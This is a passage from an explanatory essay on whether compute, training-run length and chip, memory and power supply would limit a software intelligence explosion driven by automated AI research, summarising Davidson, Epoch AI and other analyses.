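Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that estimates from other industries exaggerate the compute bottleneck. With labour and compute weighted equally, these estimates imply that unlimited research labour could make AI progress between 2 and about 100 times faster. But they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, far less than it would with millions of AI researchers. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could be cleverer and faster as well. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times.

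A commenter under Davidson's post shows how much the formula depends on its starting point by imagining a company with today's chips and one slow researcher, Bob. Someone who assumed equal weights and an elasticity of about 0.7 would conclude that even billions of geniuses could speed up Bob's work only a few times. Real AI companies already work much faster than that. The weight of each input depends on how scarce it is, so the true limit could be lower or higher than the table's figures. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is one divided by the weight of compute, so it is 1.5 if compute has two thirds of the weight and 10 if it has a tenth.

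Davidson's most important argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power researchers need for experiments. If a model of a given ability takes half the computing power to train, a company can run twice as many experiments with such models on the same chips. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the number of experiments the same chips can run would then grow as fast as AI labour, and the return would rise back from 0.3 to 0.96.

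This works only if small experiments are good enough. More efficient algorithms don't let a company run more experiments that each use all of its computers. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of nearly full-size experiments anyone could run has fallen sharply. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have made up for some of the loss.

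Individual discoveries provide evidence both for and against the view that computing power limits the speed of algorithmic progress. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. A commenter on the piece replies that researchers first found three of the largest advances it discusses, including the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), in experiments about ten million times smaller than the largest current training runs. Each experiment would have taken about an hour on one modern AI chip.

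Both can be right, since a small experiment can suggest an idea and a large one can show how valuable it is. The speed of research depends on how often ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. If nine out of ten fail, a company still needs many large runs to find the one that works, unless AI researchers learn to predict which one will.

Davidson concludes that computing power probably won't stop an acceleration in its early stages but could well do so later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without any new hardware. He makes a strong case that the industrial estimates are too pessimistic, but the range he prefers instead is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers. The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose would be a much better basis for it.

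### The length of a training run

A discovery that changes how a model is trained can help with research only after somebody has trained a model with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long this training takes, even for a company that already knows which methods to use. At that rate, the company could produce four generations of models a year if the research between runs took no time.

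Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A run longer than about nine months doesn't make economic sense, because a company that started later with better chips and algorithms could finish first. If the trend continued, runs would reach that limit around 2027.

Longer runs would slow a loop that amplifies its own gains. In Burtsev's model, at a reproduction number of 1.5, a gain can grow in a year by a factor of at most 1.7 with nine-month cycles, about 5 with three-month cycles, and about 130 with one-month cycles.

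Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that more efficient algorithms could keep speeding up both experiments and training runs. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a company can train a model in three months that would have taken nine. But the model is no more capable than it would have been, so the company has to choose between training each model faster and improving it more. Some improvements, such as better code around a finished model or extra training for particular tasks, don't need a full training run.

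Some algorithms may pay off only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. One estimate is that algorithms for the first and largest stage of training improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. A less gloomy explanation for this gap may be that companies looked for algorithms that suited large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might look for and find different ones.

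### Revenue that buys more chips

The supply of chips is not actually fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and these help to produce more capable AI. In their model, progress accelerates if three effects add up to more than one:

algorithms improving algorithms through AI + revenue buying training compute and data + revenue buying compute for research > 1

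Suppose the first effect is 0.6, roughly what the reported productivity gains at Anthropic implied, and the others are 0.3 and 0.2, two invented values. The total is 1.1, which is above 1, so a loop that would die out on fixed hardware can accelerate once its earnings buy more hardware. The chip industry had a similar loop through sales, but its growth still didn't accelerate, so the size of these effects matters more than whether they exist.

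In 2025, investors supplied much of the money for AI companies' chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in expenses that year. After paying $2.7 billion to run models for customers, Anthropic had $1.8 billion of its revenue left, less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on computing power for research and training. So the loop depended partly on what investors expected AI to earn. If they lost confidence, spending on chips could fall even while the models were improving.

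Spending on compute has continued to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, updated in November 2026, says Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold each year. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

One company can grow this fast by outbidding others for chips, but all companies together can't. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the leading developers. If those developers had 40 percent of it, they could grow to two and a half times their current computing power by taking over the rest. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year and that a faster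 build-up would require dramatic economic changes. Three doublings from $1 trillion would bring annual spending to $8 trillion, nearly 7 percent of annual world output.

Factories and power grids also take a long time to expand, even with more money. AI chips need a type of fast memory that comes almost entirely from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already sold all the memory it could make in 2026. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that new power lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and it expected data centres to use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. Local opposition also delays data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic accepts that chip manufacturing,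 the power grid or the connections between chips could limit AI progress more than intelligence does.

These limits apply mainly to growth over several years. If better algorithms made AI research ten times as fast next spring, the first year of faster research would run almost entirely on chips that already existed or were on order. A chip factory ordered that spring would still be under construction at the end of that year.
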